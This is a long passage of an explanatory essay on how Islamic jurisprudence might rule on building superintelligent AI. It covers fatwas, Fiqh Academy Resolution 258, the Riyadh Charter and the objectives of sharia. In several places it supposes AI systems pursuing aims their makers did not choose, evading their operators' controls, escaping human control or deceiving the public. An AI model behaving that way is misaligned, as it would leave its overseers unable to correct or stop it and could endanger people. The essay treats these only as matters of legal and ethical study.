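# Islamic legal arguments for prohibiting superintelligent AI

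## How Islamic law rules on a new technology

Islamic legal arguments for prohibiting the building of superintelligent AI (machines far more capable than people) rest on principles that Muslim jurists already apply to other matters. The main ones are the purposes that the law protects, the human role as steward of the earth, and the practice of prohibiting an otherwise permissible act because it leads to harm. Muslim authorities have issued rulings on AI, some of them against particular uses, but no known fatwa (a jurist's answer to a legal question) prohibits superintelligence itself. Much of the argument is therefore about what a jurist could conclude, and how firmly.

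Superintelligence means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. The definition follows the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Much of the public campaign for a ban has formed around this statement. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

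The institute released the Statement on 22 October 2025, the same day Bloomberg reported it in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time the Future of Life Institute published its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the count has since passed 71,000. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), has caused some confusion because the institute's website dates it 27 March 2026, which is not the launch date, and because it defines superintelligence by "most" cognitive tasks instead of essentially all. A ban based on "most" would apply to systems a good deal earlier.

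The religious signatories Hardin names include two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The release names no Muslim leader, but it lists only some of the signatories, so Muslim scholars may have signed. In September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence, but no government has yet enacted one.

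Moore calls creating such machines immoral as well as dangerous. But a Muslim jurist who wanted to endorse the Statement as a matter of law would have to derive a ruling from recognised sources by a recognised method.

### Sharia, fiqh and the sources of law

Muslims understand sharia as God's guidance for human conduct. Fiqh is the human effort to work out the rules of sharia, and the body of law that this effort has produced. *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence*, Fazal's study of recent juristic responses to AI, quotes the anthropologist Brinkley Messick's description of the law as "divine in origin and human in interpretation". Even an eminent jurist's opinion about AI is fiqh, not sharia itself. A Muslim can think a rule of fiqh is mistaken without thinking sharia is mistaken, and jurists can revise a rule when they find that they misread a text or misunderstood the facts.

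Sunni legal theory recognises four main sources: the Qur'an, the hadith, consensus and analogy. The hadith are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved, and scholars grade them by the reliability of the people who passed them on. Consensus is the agreement of the qualified jurists of an age. In the strict sense all of them must agree, so consensus is powerful where it exists but hard to establish. Analogy extends a ruling from a case that the texts settle to a new case where the reason for the ruling also applies.

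The textbook example of analogy is the ban on wine. The Qur'an forbids wine, and jurists conclude that the reason is intoxication, so they also forbid an intoxicating drug that was unknown in the seventh century. Most of the difficulty is in identifying the reason for a rule, because the text often doesn't give one and jurists can disagree about what it was. The texts don't explicitly mention superintelligence and there is no consensus on it, so a ruling would rest mainly on analogy and on the broader principles that jurists have drawn from the texts as a whole.

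Ijtihad is a qualified jurist's reasoning on a question that the texts do not settle. This reasoning can be wrong, and according to a well-known hadith, a judge who reasons to the right answer receives two rewards, while one who reasons but errs still receives one. Disagreement is therefore normal. Sunni jurists mostly work within four schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which are named after eighth- and ninth-century jurists and accept one another as legitimate. Prothom Alo's *যে ৫ কারণে এআই থেকে পাওয়া ‘মাসআলা’ গ্রহণ করা যাবে না*, a Bengali newspaper article on why an AI answer is not a fatwa, gives an example of their disagreement, a supplication in the dawn prayer that one school treats as established practice and another does not prescribe.

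Twelver Shia Muslims, the largest Shia branch, use reason as a source of law in place of the analogy on the Sunni list. Believers who are not trained jurists each choose a living senior jurist, a *marja*, and follow his rulings. If one *marja* declared superintelligence forbidden, that would settle the question only for his own followers.

### The five classes of act

Jurists place every human act in one of five classes, according to how doing or omitting it affects the person's standing before God.

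| Class | Doing the act | Leaving it undone |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | earns reward | is a sin |
| Recommended | earns reward | is no sin |
| Permissible | neutral | neutral |
| Disliked | is no sin | earns reward |
| Forbidden | is a sin | earns reward |

An argument for prohibiting superintelligence has to place it in the bottom row, "forbidden". Showing that the project is unwise, or that a pious engineer would do better to avoid it, establishes only that it is "disliked". Hanafi jurists divide this end of the scale more finely. They reserve "forbidden" for acts ruled out by a text whose authenticity and meaning are certain, and classify an act as disliked to the point of prohibition when the evidence against it is strong but only probable. Since any case against superintelligence would rest on inference and estimates of risk, a Hanafi who accepted the case might well choose the second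 category. That would make little difference to a believer deciding whether to work on the technology, because committing an act in either category is a sin.

### What a fatwa is and whom it binds

A mufti is a jurist who issues fatwas. The thirteenth-century Maliki jurist al-Qarafi, whom Fazal uses as his guide, compared the mufti to a translator who conveys his patron's words to people who do not understand them. In this analogy the patron is God, and a fatwa is a report of what the law is. Its recipient can accept or reject it, so the historian Sherman Jackson describes its force as "voluntary assent". A judge's verdict, by contrast, settles a dispute between parties, and the state enforces it. But Jackson observes that once people take a fatwa as a faithful account of God's will, they may act on it without any supervision by the state.

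A fatwa can also depend on who asks for it. Prothom Alo retells a hadith in which the Prophet allowed an old man to kiss his wife while fasting but refused a young man who asked to do the same. A mufti's answer to one engineer about one job is therefore weak evidence of what the same mufti would tell a government.

The requirements for issuing fatwas loosened over time. Fazal reports that eleventh-century theorists expected a mufti to be capable of ijtihad. By the middle of the thirteenth century, scholars who merely followed an established school commonly gave fatwas, and the jurist Ibn Daqiq al-Id defended the practice, arguing that the stricter rule would cause hardship. The looser requirement works well for questions that earlier jurists have answered, but it helps less with new ones. Qatar's automated Fatwa Chat treats the two kinds of question differently. According to IslamOnline's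 *Katara Tech Forum 2026*, it searches a database of more than 400,000 verified fatwas and refers novel and complex questions that need ijtihad to human muftis. A question about superintelligence would be new, so it would go to a human mufti.

Many states now appoint an official mufti or run a fatwa office. Egypt's fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, dates from 1895. According to iAfrica's *Egypt’s Dar al-Ifta Bans Use of AI Tools Like ChatGPT*, it has issued a fatwa against relying independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Qur'an. It reasoned that the systems do not understand the text, that they mix sources of unequal quality, and that nobody with scholarly training oversees or can verify the result. Although the headline says "Bans", the fatwa is a religious ruling that the practice is impermissible for Muslims, and Egypt would have to pass a law to make it an offence.

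Collective bodies grew in importance partly because organ transplants, cloning and stem cells raised questions that no mufti's training covered. Fazal writes that jurists responded by reasoning together and systematically consulting scientists, a practice called collective ijtihad. The most prominent such forum on AI is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a subsidiary of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (an intergovernmental body of Muslim-majority states). Individual jurists submit papers, participants debate them in session, and the Academy adopts a resolution.

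A single mufti's fatwa usually addresses one person's circumstances, while an academy's resolution addresses a general question and carries the authority of many jurists from several schools. A resolution is not consensus in the strict sense, because an academy does not include every qualified living jurist, and governments can ignore it. A paper submitted to a session has less authority than a resolution, because it gives one scholar's view and only a resolution states the Academy's position. The Academy's resolution on AI is Resolution 258, which permits the technology on conditions.

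### From the facts to a ruling

Jurists have a maxim that judging a thing depends on first conceiving it correctly. Fazal lists a sound conception of the matter among the core requirements of ijtihad, and the history of technology in Muslim societies supports this. In the early twentieth century Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i, later Mufti of Egypt, wrote a treatise on whether a telegraphed report of a new moon sighting counted as evidence. The fasting month begins with such a sighting, and the established norms favoured witnesses who testified in person, so he had to work out what a telegram was before he could apply them.

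Jurists can also revise their rulings on a technology. A South Asian Hanafi mufti of the same century first held that using a loudspeaker invalidated ritual prayer. He later revised the fatwa to allow the device but discourage its use. Ali Altaf Mian, who reconstructed the episode, attributes the change to the mufti's commitment to Hanafi methods of reasoning rather than to his simply giving in to modern habits.

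The fullest worked example on AI is a paper that Shawqi Allam, a former Grand Mufti of Egypt, presented to the Fiqh Academy's session in Doha in 2025. Fazal sets out its steps. Allam first surveys what AI does in medicine, finance, industry, services and education, and he rules on each field separately. On fatwas, he rules that a mufti may use AI to research an issue and its evidence, because it saves time for the mufti and the person asking, but that handing the mufti's office to a machine is impermissible.

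Allam gives four grounds for that second ruling. A machine cannot understand the particular case independently, assign it to the right category of law, tell when an answer applies to everyone, or perceive the time, place and custom on which a fatwa depends. He then weighs benefits against harms and uses established legal theories to ask whether a machine can have legal capacity, who is liable for the damage it does, when necessity (such as an urgent medical need) changes the ruling, and whether the principle of blocking the means to harm applies to digital crime.

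All four grounds are claims about what machines cannot do, so they are a poor basis for any ruling on superintelligence, which by definition would classify cases and understand local custom better than any mufti. Evidence that current tools fail does not solve this problem. Prothom Alo cites a researcher who asked ChatGPT and Bard 30 religious questions and found most of the answers incomplete or wrong, but Google retired the name Bard in early 2024, and the models have changed greatly since.

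Accountability is a stronger ground. The same article points out that a mufti answers to God for a wrong ruling, whereas a machine has no religious obligations. Sa'eid Farhan, another mufti whose work Fazal discusses, similarly argues that the classical conditions for the office presuppose a human being. More computing power would not meet that objection. But the objection covers only the delegation of a religious office, and a jurist would need a further argument to extend it to other kinds of authority or to building the machine.

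Fazal objects more broadly that the jurists he studied treat AI as a neutral instrument and ask what people use it for. He thinks this leaves out the companies, markets and states that shape the technology before anyone uses it. This seems a fair criticism of Allam's paper, and it matters more for superintelligence than for a research assistant. Jurists who rule use by use have no obvious way to classify a system that could do nearly everything. The Statement's signatories also object to developing superintelligence, which comes before any use.

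A jurist could rule on building superintelligence before anyone has succeeded, because the attempt to build it is real. The legal historian Wael Hallaq stresses that fatwas arose from real people's problems, not hypothetical cases. According to the Future of Life Institute, leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade, and an engineer at one of them could already ask a mufti whether the work is permitted.

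The conception of the facts would be the hard part. Scientists disagree about whether people could control such a system, and a mufti cannot independently judge who is right. Mohammed Ghaly, a scholar of Islamic bioethics, coined the term "co-muftis" for biomedical scientists whose advice to jurists had begun to shape rulings as well as inform them. Scientists could have even more influence over a ruling on superintelligence. If a jurist accepts his advisers' view that it would probably escape human control, he already has most of the case for prohibition before he consults any legal text. If they expect a controllable tool, he will probably permit it with conditions.

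## The presumption that AI is permitted, and its conditions

A jurist who has a sound conception of superintelligence next asks what the law presumes about it. For most things people make and do, Islamic law presumes that God allows them unless evidence shows otherwise. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy applied this presumption of permissibility to AI in 2025 and attached six conditions. The case for a ban depends heavily on whether superintelligence could meet them.

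### Where the presumption comes from

Jurists usually cite two verses for the presumption that things are permitted. In Qur'an 2:29 God "created for you all that is on the earth", and in 45:13 He has subjected to people whatever is in the heavens and on the earth. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, one of the best-known jurists of the twentieth century, opened his handbook *The Lawful and the Prohibited in Islam* with the presumption and quoted both verses. The reasoning is that God would not create things for people's benefit and then forbid them in general, so anyone who claims that something is prohibited has to show that it is an exception.

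There is also a hadith in which people ask the Prophet about ghee, cheese and furs, and he answers that God has pardoned whatever He passed over in silence. Al-Tirmidhi, the ninth-century scholar who recorded it, thought the words more likely came from the Prophet's companion Salman. Still, the question is a fair model for a new technology, because people were asking whether they could use things that no text named.

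Jurists do not extend the presumption to worship. Only revelation can show how God wants people to worship, so they presume that any new form of worship, such as a sixth daily prayer, is prohibited. Many jurists also presume prohibition for sexual relations, which need a valid marriage, and for meat, which needs a valid slaughter. Building a computer system is an ordinary dealing, and the fourteenth-century Hanbali jurist Ibn Taymiyya held that in ordinary dealings people may do whatever God has not forbidden.

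A more important limit on the presumption for superintelligence concerns harm. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, a Shafi'i theorist who died in 1210, held that beneficial things are permitted by default and harmful things are prohibited by default. A jurist must therefore decide whether something is beneficial or harmful before applying either default. This is easy for a food like cheese, and for today's AI systems a jurist can examine their record of use. Superintelligence has no such record, and people disagree about whether it would be beneficial or harmful.

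Jurists and theologians also disputed the foundations of this presumption, asking what status human acts had before revelation. Some thought the acts were forbidden, because the world belongs to God and it is wrong to use an owner's property without permission. Others thought they were permitted, because God loses nothing when people use the world, just as the owner of a wall loses nothing when a passer-by rests in its shade. The Ash'aris, a major Sunni school of theology, replied that acts have no legal status until God assigns one. Al-Suyuti, a Shafi'i scholar who died in 1505, claimed that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, presumed prohibition, but many Hanafis themselves upheld permissibility.

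Even the meaning of the verses is disputed. The thirteenth-century commentator al-Qurtubi was not persuaded by how jurists used 2:29 and 45:13. He read 2:29 as an invitation to reflect on God's signs, because the surrounding lines are about life, death and the making of the heavens.

Most jurists today accept the presumption regardless, so a case against superintelligence that began by rejecting it would convince few of them. A general presumption of prohibition would also have applied to the telegraph and the loudspeaker. A narrower argument, though probably no more than suggestive, is that 45:13 refers to things God has subjected to people, and a system that nobody could control would not be subject to people in any obvious sense. A jurist could conclude that the verse gives no permission to build one. But people don't control the sun and moon either, and commentators generally take "subjected"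 to mean that such things serve human needs.

### Who has to prove what

The presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a ban. An engineer can build an AI system without a text that authorises it, so an opponent needs evidence against it, such as a text, an analogy with something the law already forbids, or a sufficiently serious harm. Qur'an 16:116 warns against falsely declaring things lawful or forbidden, so a jurist does wrong if he prohibits something without evidence.

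A jurist who presumes that AI is permitted must also meet certain conditions. At the same session as its AI ruling, the Academy adopted Resolution 257 on *istishab*, the presumption of continuity, under which a ruling stays in force until evidence requires a change. Jurists commonly treat the presumption of permissibility as one application of it. Under the resolution, printed in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News* (2025), only someone qualified for ijtihad may apply istishab to actual cases. He must observe the objectives of sharia (the purposes that the law serves) and be reasonably certain, "after exerting full effort in investigation and research", that nothing negates the original ruling.

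So a mufti could not permit superintelligence just because no text mentions it. He would have to investigate the claim that it would escape human control and become reasonably certain that the claim doesn't change the ruling. Given how much scientists disagree, he might not reach that certainty. He could not then rely on continuity to permit superintelligence, though his uncertainty alone would not make it forbidden.

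### What Resolution 258 contains

The council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy met in Doha from 4 to 8 May 2025 and discussed twelve subjects. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, ICESCO (2025), had announced that the AI session would review 33 research papers. The Academy's resulting ruling, *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is very short by comparison.

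The Academy defines AI as "a modern technology based on programs and machines that simulate human intelligence". It adds that the technology has numerous benefits and some potential harms. Its default ruling is that both the development and the use of AI are permissible, subject to six conditions:

1. The purpose of creating, using and funding it must be lawful, and so must its outcomes.
2. It must do good and guard against harm.
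3. It must not demean any religion, what its followers believe, or its symbols.
4. It must keep information safe and respect the rights and freedoms of individuals and of the public.
5. It must not involve threats to the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. Its use must be honest, properly documented and transparent.

The Academy calls for a study of whether the law may grant AI legal personality, and for specialised symposiums on AI, its developments and its ethics. It does not mention superintelligence or name any level of capability at which the default ruling would change.

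The preamble gives some idea of what the council had in mind. It lists the Academy's earlier resolutions on moral rights, smart contracts, and praying behind an imam over the telephone, radio or television, none of which raised any question of human control. But the Academy deliberately covered the development and funding of AI as well as its use, so Fazal's complaint that jurists consider AI only when someone uses it applies less to the resolution than to Allam's paper. A Muslim engineer or investor could look to the resolution for guidance before a superintelligent system existed.

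Permitting something by default and then attaching conditions is also close to standard practice for the Academy. In Resolution 260, from the same session, it permits digital games provided that they contain nothing prohibited, do not harm religion, self, intellect, wealth or progeny, involve no aggression, and do not lead players to neglect their duties. The default ruling on AI is therefore not a special endorsement. If anything, the Academy asks more of AI, which must bring some benefit, while a harmless game would be permitted even if it were pointless.

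### Which conditions superintelligence might fail

An insult to religion or a leak of private data is usually a fault in one product, and its makers can fix it. The conditions on purpose, benefit and security are better grounds for objecting to superintelligence itself.

A company that wants to build superintelligence can easily state a lawful purpose. It will probably say that it hopes to cure diseases and speed up science, both of which Islamic law permits. To find the purpose unlawful, a jurist would need evidence of another aim, such as a government's plan to use the system to subjugate its neighbours. The condition on funding is more concrete. Islamic law forbids interest, so a laboratory that paid for its data centres with conventional loans would have a problem. A laboratory that borrowed to build a translation app would have the same problem, and either could raise the money another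 way.

Superintelligence differs from other AI mainly on the requirement of lawful outcomes, because a developer who cannot predict or correct what a system will do cannot vouch that its outcomes will be lawful. To show that superintelligence fails this requirement, a critic would need evidence that very capable systems pursue aims their makers did not choose, and that the makers cannot reliably prevent this. However, the English wording is loose, and "outcomes" may cover only the results the makers intend, in which case the word adds little to the requirement of a lawful purpose.

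The benefit condition must require weighing benefits against harms, because the Academy acknowledges that AI has potential harms and permits it anyway. The most useful evidence for a critic would be a finding by qualified scientists that no known method would keep a superintelligent system under control, together with an account of what people stood to lose. How likely that loss must be before it counts depends on the doctrine of blocking the means to harm. A developer could answer that the benefits would be enormous too, but benefits that people could get from more limited systems, such as programs that read X-rays, do little to justify a superintelligent one.

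The security condition covers "threats", and a threat exists before anyone has come to harm, so a critic would not have to wait for a disaster to invoke it. Relevant evidence would include tests in which a less capable forerunner evaded its operators' controls, or a credible demonstration that a superintelligent system could defeat a state's defences. But if every threat counted, the condition would rule out almost all AI, since criminals can use an ordinary chatbot for fraud. The Academy can't have meant that, because it ruled that AI is permitted by default. There must therefore be a threshold, but the Academy did not set one. A government could also use the same condition to argue for building superintelligence, on the grounds that national security requires it to do so before a rival does.

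### Permitted until proven harmful, or already excluded

The resolution can be read as permitting superintelligence until someone shows harm. Superintelligence is a kind of AI, and the Academy permits the development of AI without making an exception for advanced systems. The Academy was also willing to defer rulings. At the same session, it postponed its ruling on stunning birds before slaughter until further research could establish whether current methods meet the law's requirements, and it deferred a ruling on eating insects because the issue was complex. Resolution 257 also supports this reading, because under it a ruling remains in place when there is only doubt about whether it has ceased.

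The argument's weak point is its assumption that superintelligence is the same matter as the AI on which the Academy ruled. The Academy's definition covers machines that simulate human intelligence, and a superintelligent system would far exceed human intelligence. As Resolution 257 states, continuity can extend an existing ruling but cannot create a new one. If superintelligence is a new matter, its defenders must rely on the general presumption of permissibility, which again raises al-Razi's question about benefit and harm.

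The other reading is that the conditions already exclude a system nobody can control. In Islamic legal theory, a ruling cannot hold unless its condition is met, though meeting the condition does not guarantee the ruling. The usual example is ablution, the ritual washing before prayer, without which the prayer is invalid. Likewise, if a system's makers could not ensure that it brought benefit and prevented harm, permission would never apply to it, and nobody would need to issue a separate prohibition.

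These readings differ largely over who bears the burden of proof when there is doubt, a problem jurists have worked on for centuries. Most schools allow a worshipper who knows he washed, but doubts whether he has since lost his ritual purity, to pray, though the Malikis generally tell him to wash again. A worshipper who doubts whether he washed at all may not pray. The developer of superintelligence is like the first worshipper if superintelligence is a continuation of permitted AI, and like the second if it is a new thing that has yet to satisfy the conditions.

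Al-Qarafi, whose account of the mufti's office Fazal follows, distinguished in his book *al-Furuq* between conditions and impediments, which are facts that block a ruling. Doubt about whether a condition holds suspends the ruling, but doubt about whether an impediment exists does not. The Academy phrases the benefit requirement as something AI must do, so it resembles a true condition, and the developer would have to satisfy it. It phrases the security requirement as something AI must not involve, so it resembles an impediment, and the critic would have to prove the threat. The Academy calls all six requirements "conditions" and may not have intended this distinction. But a jurist who applied it could find that the developer had no permission to rely on, even though nobody had proved a threat to security.

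The restrictive reading seems closer to the words "subject to", but it may be narrower than its supporters would like. It excludes a system that nobody can control, without settling whether superintelligence would be such a system. Scientists would have to show that it would be. If they developed a reliable method of control, the project could go ahead as long as it met the other conditions. This is close to part of what the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for, which is a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and control. The statement also requires strong public support, which is not among the six conditions.

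### The Riyadh Charter and human control

None of the six conditions explicitly requires human control. This is a little surprising, because the council had reviewed the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World, which does include it.

In 2022, ICESCO's executive council asked it to prepare a charter covering AI and the metaverse. Workshops in Muscat and Rabat followed in the summer of 2024. ICESCO (2024) announced the charter's launch at a summit in Riyadh that September, jointly with the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a government agency. The Saudi National Commission for Education, Culture and Science also collaborated, according to ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), published in *The Journal of Social Encounters*. Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025) reports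 that fifty-three member states approved the Charter unanimously at a meeting in Tunisia. Their approval makes it a statement of shared policy, but it is not a fatwa and does not place superintelligence in any of the five classes of act.

ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a guide to the project for education ministers, sorts the principles into four groups:

| Group | Principles |
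|---|---|
| Overarching | relevance, resilience, precautionary prudence |
| Ethical design | human dignity, fairness, well-being, solidarity |
| Ethical conduct | wisdom, responsibility, competence, reliability |
| Ethical governance | human control over AI systems, accountability for their effects, redress and compensation for harm |

ICESCO also proposes a principle of "truth and authenticity" to protect the integrity of human knowledge. Human control and precautionary prudence are the obvious principles to cite against superintelligence. But ICESCO takes precautionary prudence to mean that people should implement AI cautiously to avoid unintended harm, so using it as a reason to stop would require a further argument.

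The guide's account of the principles contains nothing specific to superintelligence, but one of the models ICESCO lists for the Charter, the Asilomar AI Principles, does address it. These principles came out of a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, which later released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. They include strict safety and control measures for self-improving systems, and would allow superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity. ICESCO, by contrast, emphasises its concern that the Islamic world will receive only 2 percent of AI's global benefits by 2030, and it presents AI as a continuation of Islam's scientific traditions.

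Human control is less prominent in the plans for implementing the Charter. ICESCO and SDAIA signed an agreement to implement it in December 2025, and their announcement lists seven principles (ICESCO, 2025). These cover fairness and integrity, security and privacy, reliability and safety, openness about how a system reaches its results, responsibility for what it does, benefits to society and the environment, and "humanity". The list closely matches the national AI ethics principles that SDAIA published in 2022. It doesn't name human control or precaution, though "humanity" and "reliability and safety" could partly cover them.

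Salim AlMalik, ICESCO's director-general and a member of the Academy since 2020, presented the Charter at the Doha session on AI. According to ICESCO (2025), he was also the session's rapporteur and chaired the committee that drafted its decisions. Senior scholars at the session called for the council to include the Charter in its final recommendations and circulate it to all 57 member states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Resolution 258 records only that the council reviewed the Charter, and neither recommendation mentions it. The council may have thought that the conditions on harm and security already required human control, or it may not have considered systems that people might be unable to control. Either way, a jurist who wants to require human control of superintelligence can cite the Charter as evidence of what Muslim governments have endorsed, but he would have to derive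 the legal requirement from the conditions on outcomes, benefit and security.

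## The objectives of sharia and what superintelligence would threaten

The Academy requires AI to do good and guard against harm, but it did not list which benefits and harms count. Jurists usually take these from the objectives of sharia (*maqasid al-sharia*). The five classical objectives are the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Human extinction would destroy all five, so the objectives are an obvious place to look for a case against superintelligence. Deriving a prohibition from that threat is harder, and the jurist who did most to establish the list also set strict limits on how others could use it.

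### Five interests and three ranks

Al-Ghazali, a Shafi'i jurist and theologian who died in 1111, gave the classical statement of these objectives in *al-Mustasfa*, a treatise on legal theory, while discussing public interest (*maslaha*). The word ordinarily means gaining a benefit or avoiding a harm. In *The Theory of al-Masalih al-Mursalah in Islamic Law*, Mtupah (1990) quotes al-Ghazali setting that sense aside because people seek benefits for all sorts of ends of their own. For a jurist, an interest is whatever preserves the five things the law exists to protect. Anything that fails to preserve them is a harm, and removing it is also an interest.

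According to Kamali's *History and Jurisprudence of the Maqāṣid* (2021), al-Ghazali inferred the five objectives from the penalties in the Qur'an and hadith. He reasoned that the law punishes murder to protect life, wine-drinking to protect the intellect, adultery to protect the family, and theft to protect property.

His teacher al-Juwayni had already sorted interests into three ranks. Necessities are things without which people die or society breaks down. Needs are things whose absence causes hardship but not collapse, which is why a traveller may postpone fasting. Refinements, such as cleanliness and good manners, make life better. When interests of different ranks conflict, the lower one gives way. Kamali adds that a need becomes a necessity when it concerns the public at large, as with renting, which one person can do without but a whole society can't.

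Al-Shatibi, an Andalusian Maliki who died in 1388, developed the fullest classical theory of the law's objectives. He argued that no single verse proves that the law protects life or property, but that jurists can be certain it does because many separate rulings make sense only on that assumption. He also described two ways of preserving an interest, which Muhammad (2024), in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, applies to AI. The first is to establish and strengthen the interest, and the second is to avert whatever disrupts it, including anticipated disruptions. A jurist who follows al-Shatibi therefore doesn't have to wait until a technology has done damage.

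Most jurists put religion first and life second. The order is less strict than it sounds, since Qur'an 16:106 excuses a believer who denies his faith under duress while his heart remains firm. Al-Shatibi thought the five objectives depended on one another. If there were no people, nobody would practise religion, and if people lost their reason, they would no longer have religious duties. The order would therefore hardly matter if superintelligence caused human extinction. It could matter in a less extreme case, such as if superintelligence lengthened people's lives but they stopped thinking for themselves.

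Later jurists enlarged the list. Al-Qarafi added honour because the law has a separate penalty for slander. Ibn Ashur, a Tunisian jurist who died in 1973, thought honour was only a need, but he counted equality and freedom among the law's aims and held that its general purpose is to preserve the order of the community. More recent writers have gone further, and the Egyptian scholar Gamal Attia proposed 24 objectives, some of them for humanity as a whole.

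Ibn Ashur also changed how jurists could read the original five objectives. He considered retaliation for murder the weakest protection of life, because it comes after the victim is dead. He thought it more important to prevent deaths, for example by fighting epidemics, and cited the caliph Umar, who kept an army out of Syria because of plague. This emphasis on prevention is closer to the reasoning behind a ban on superintelligence than anything in the older discussion of penalties.

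### What superintelligence could do to each interest

The *Statement on Superintelligence* lists its signatories' fears that people will become economically obsolete and lose freedom, dignity and control, that national security will suffer, and that humanity could die out. Muslim scholars who apply the objectives of sharia to AI mostly discuss existing systems, so much of what follows extends their points to superintelligence.

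The threat of extinction falls first under the objective of protecting life. If a superintelligent system had aims its makers did not choose and people stood in its way, they might be unable to stop it, because it would be better than they are at science, planning and persuasion. Supporters of the technology also appeal to the protection of life, claiming that superintelligence could cure diseases that have defeated doctors. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics in the Light of Islamic Jurisprudence* (Din and Aslam, 2025) quotes Qur'an 5:32, according to which saving one life is like saving all mankind, in support of AI for diagnosis and surgery. Muhammad gives the example of MYCIN, an early program that identified the bacteria behind a blood infection and suggested a drug and dose.

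Both claims concern life, so a jurist can't use the ranking of interests to choose between them. But disease kills people in a society that carries on, while extinction would kill everyone. A jurist who follows Ibn Ashur in considering the community as well as its members would probably give extinction more weight, even before asking how likely it was.

Extinction also threatens lineage. Din and Aslam object to reproductive technology that obscures who a child's father is, and approve of AI that helps a married couple have children. Ibn Ashur's view of lineage applies more directly to superintelligence. He doubted that a community strictly needs to know whose son each person is, but he was sure that it needs to keep having children, because otherwise the species would dwindle. On this view, a machine that wiped out humanity would violate two necessities, life and lineage.

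The main fear for the intellect is dependence. Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, warn that people who rely on AI for decisions may become morally complacent and hand their responsibilities to an algorithm. In Islamic ethics a person answers to God for their intentions, so this dependence is a moral problem as well as a loss of skill. A superintelligent adviser would make it worse because the adviser would usually be right, leaving people little reason to overrule it. The claimed benefit for the intellect is education, perhaps with an excellent tutor for every child.

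The law's treatment of wine is an imperfect model for dependence on AI, because a drunk person can't reason, while someone with a brilliant adviser still can but may not bother. That looks like damage to a need, though a jurist could treat it as damage to a necessity if it affected a whole society. Deliberate deception is a closer parallel to wine. Din and Aslam object to deepfakes and to algorithms that manipulate opinion, and a system able to mislead everyone at once would come much nearer to disabling a community's judgement.

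The threat to religion most specific to superintelligence is *shirk*, the sin of associating partners with God. Sembok (2025) discusses superintelligence, along with hypothetical stages he calls "God-like AI" and "Cosmic AI", and warns that people who misunderstand them might attribute divine qualities to a machine. This seems a weak ground for prohibition. Jurists forbid making idols, but an idol's maker intends others to worship it, and AI companies are not building superintelligence to be worshipped. A mufti could tell believers not to revere the machine without forbidding engineers to build it. The claimed benefit to religion, that AI can spread sound religious knowledge if scholars check it, is also modest.

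Property is under threat if human work loses its value. Nawi, Khamis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence Research for Islamic Ethical Guidelines*, worry that workers displaced by AI will be unable to afford daily necessities. Superintelligence would put far more workers at risk, and its owners could become enormously rich. Under Qur'an 59:7, wealth should not circulate only among the rich. But supporters of superintelligence expect rapid growth, and a government could tax the owners and distribute the proceeds. A jurist would have reason to recommend this before considering a ban.

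Extinction is the strongest of these arguments for stopping the technology altogether. A permanent loss of human control might be the second strongest, but it fits awkwardly under the five classical objectives unless it also kills people. It fits better under freedom, an objective that Ibn Ashur added, so a jurist who accepts only the classical five could reject the argument.

### What scholars of the objectives have concluded

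Din and Aslam come closest to a prohibition. They would ban lethal autonomous systems because these remove human moral judgement from decisions about life and death. That reason seems to apply equally to an uncontrollable superintelligence, but they do not draw that conclusion, and they say that the way forward is "not to reject AI". They recommend standing councils of jurists and engineers, independent audits, and ethical training for programmers. They cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book known for arguing that such a machine could destroy humanity, but to support points about dignity and inequality.

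Nawi and colleagues discuss extinction. They distinguish narrow AI, general AI that matches human thought, and superintelligence that surpasses it, and they report the fears of Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others. They recommend the objectives of sharia as a basis for research guidelines. They consider improving human life through science a collective duty, meaning the whole community must ensure that someone performs it, so they start out in favour of research. However, they think AI should supplement human intelligence, not replace it. It is hard to see how a system that outperformed everyone at essentially everything would only supplement human intelligence.

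The others are further from a ban. Kannike and Fahm call for rigorous ethical oversight, Muhammad mostly matches existing applications to the interests they serve, and Sembok asks whether the more godlike stages are achievable. None of these five works concludes that superintelligence should be prohibited, but they are a small part of a growing literature, and another scholar may have argued for a prohibition.

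Their method probably helps explain this. A writer who lists the harms and benefits of AI under five headings will usually conclude that people should keep the benefits and regulate the harms. To conclude that AI should be prohibited, the writer would also need a rule for when a harm is serious enough to forbid the whole activity. Al-Ghazali proposed a rule of roughly this kind.

### Al-Ghazali's three conditions

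Al-Ghazali classified interests by how the texts treat them. Jurists may extend by analogy the interests that a text supports, but not those that a text rules out, however sensible they seem. His example of an interest ruled out by a text was the advice given to a king who broke the Ramadan fast by having sex. The penance is to free a slave or, for someone who cannot, to fast for two months. A scholar told the king to fast, since freeing a slave would cost him too little to deter him. Al-Ghazali rejected the advice because it replaced the penance in the text with the scholar's own idea of deterrence.

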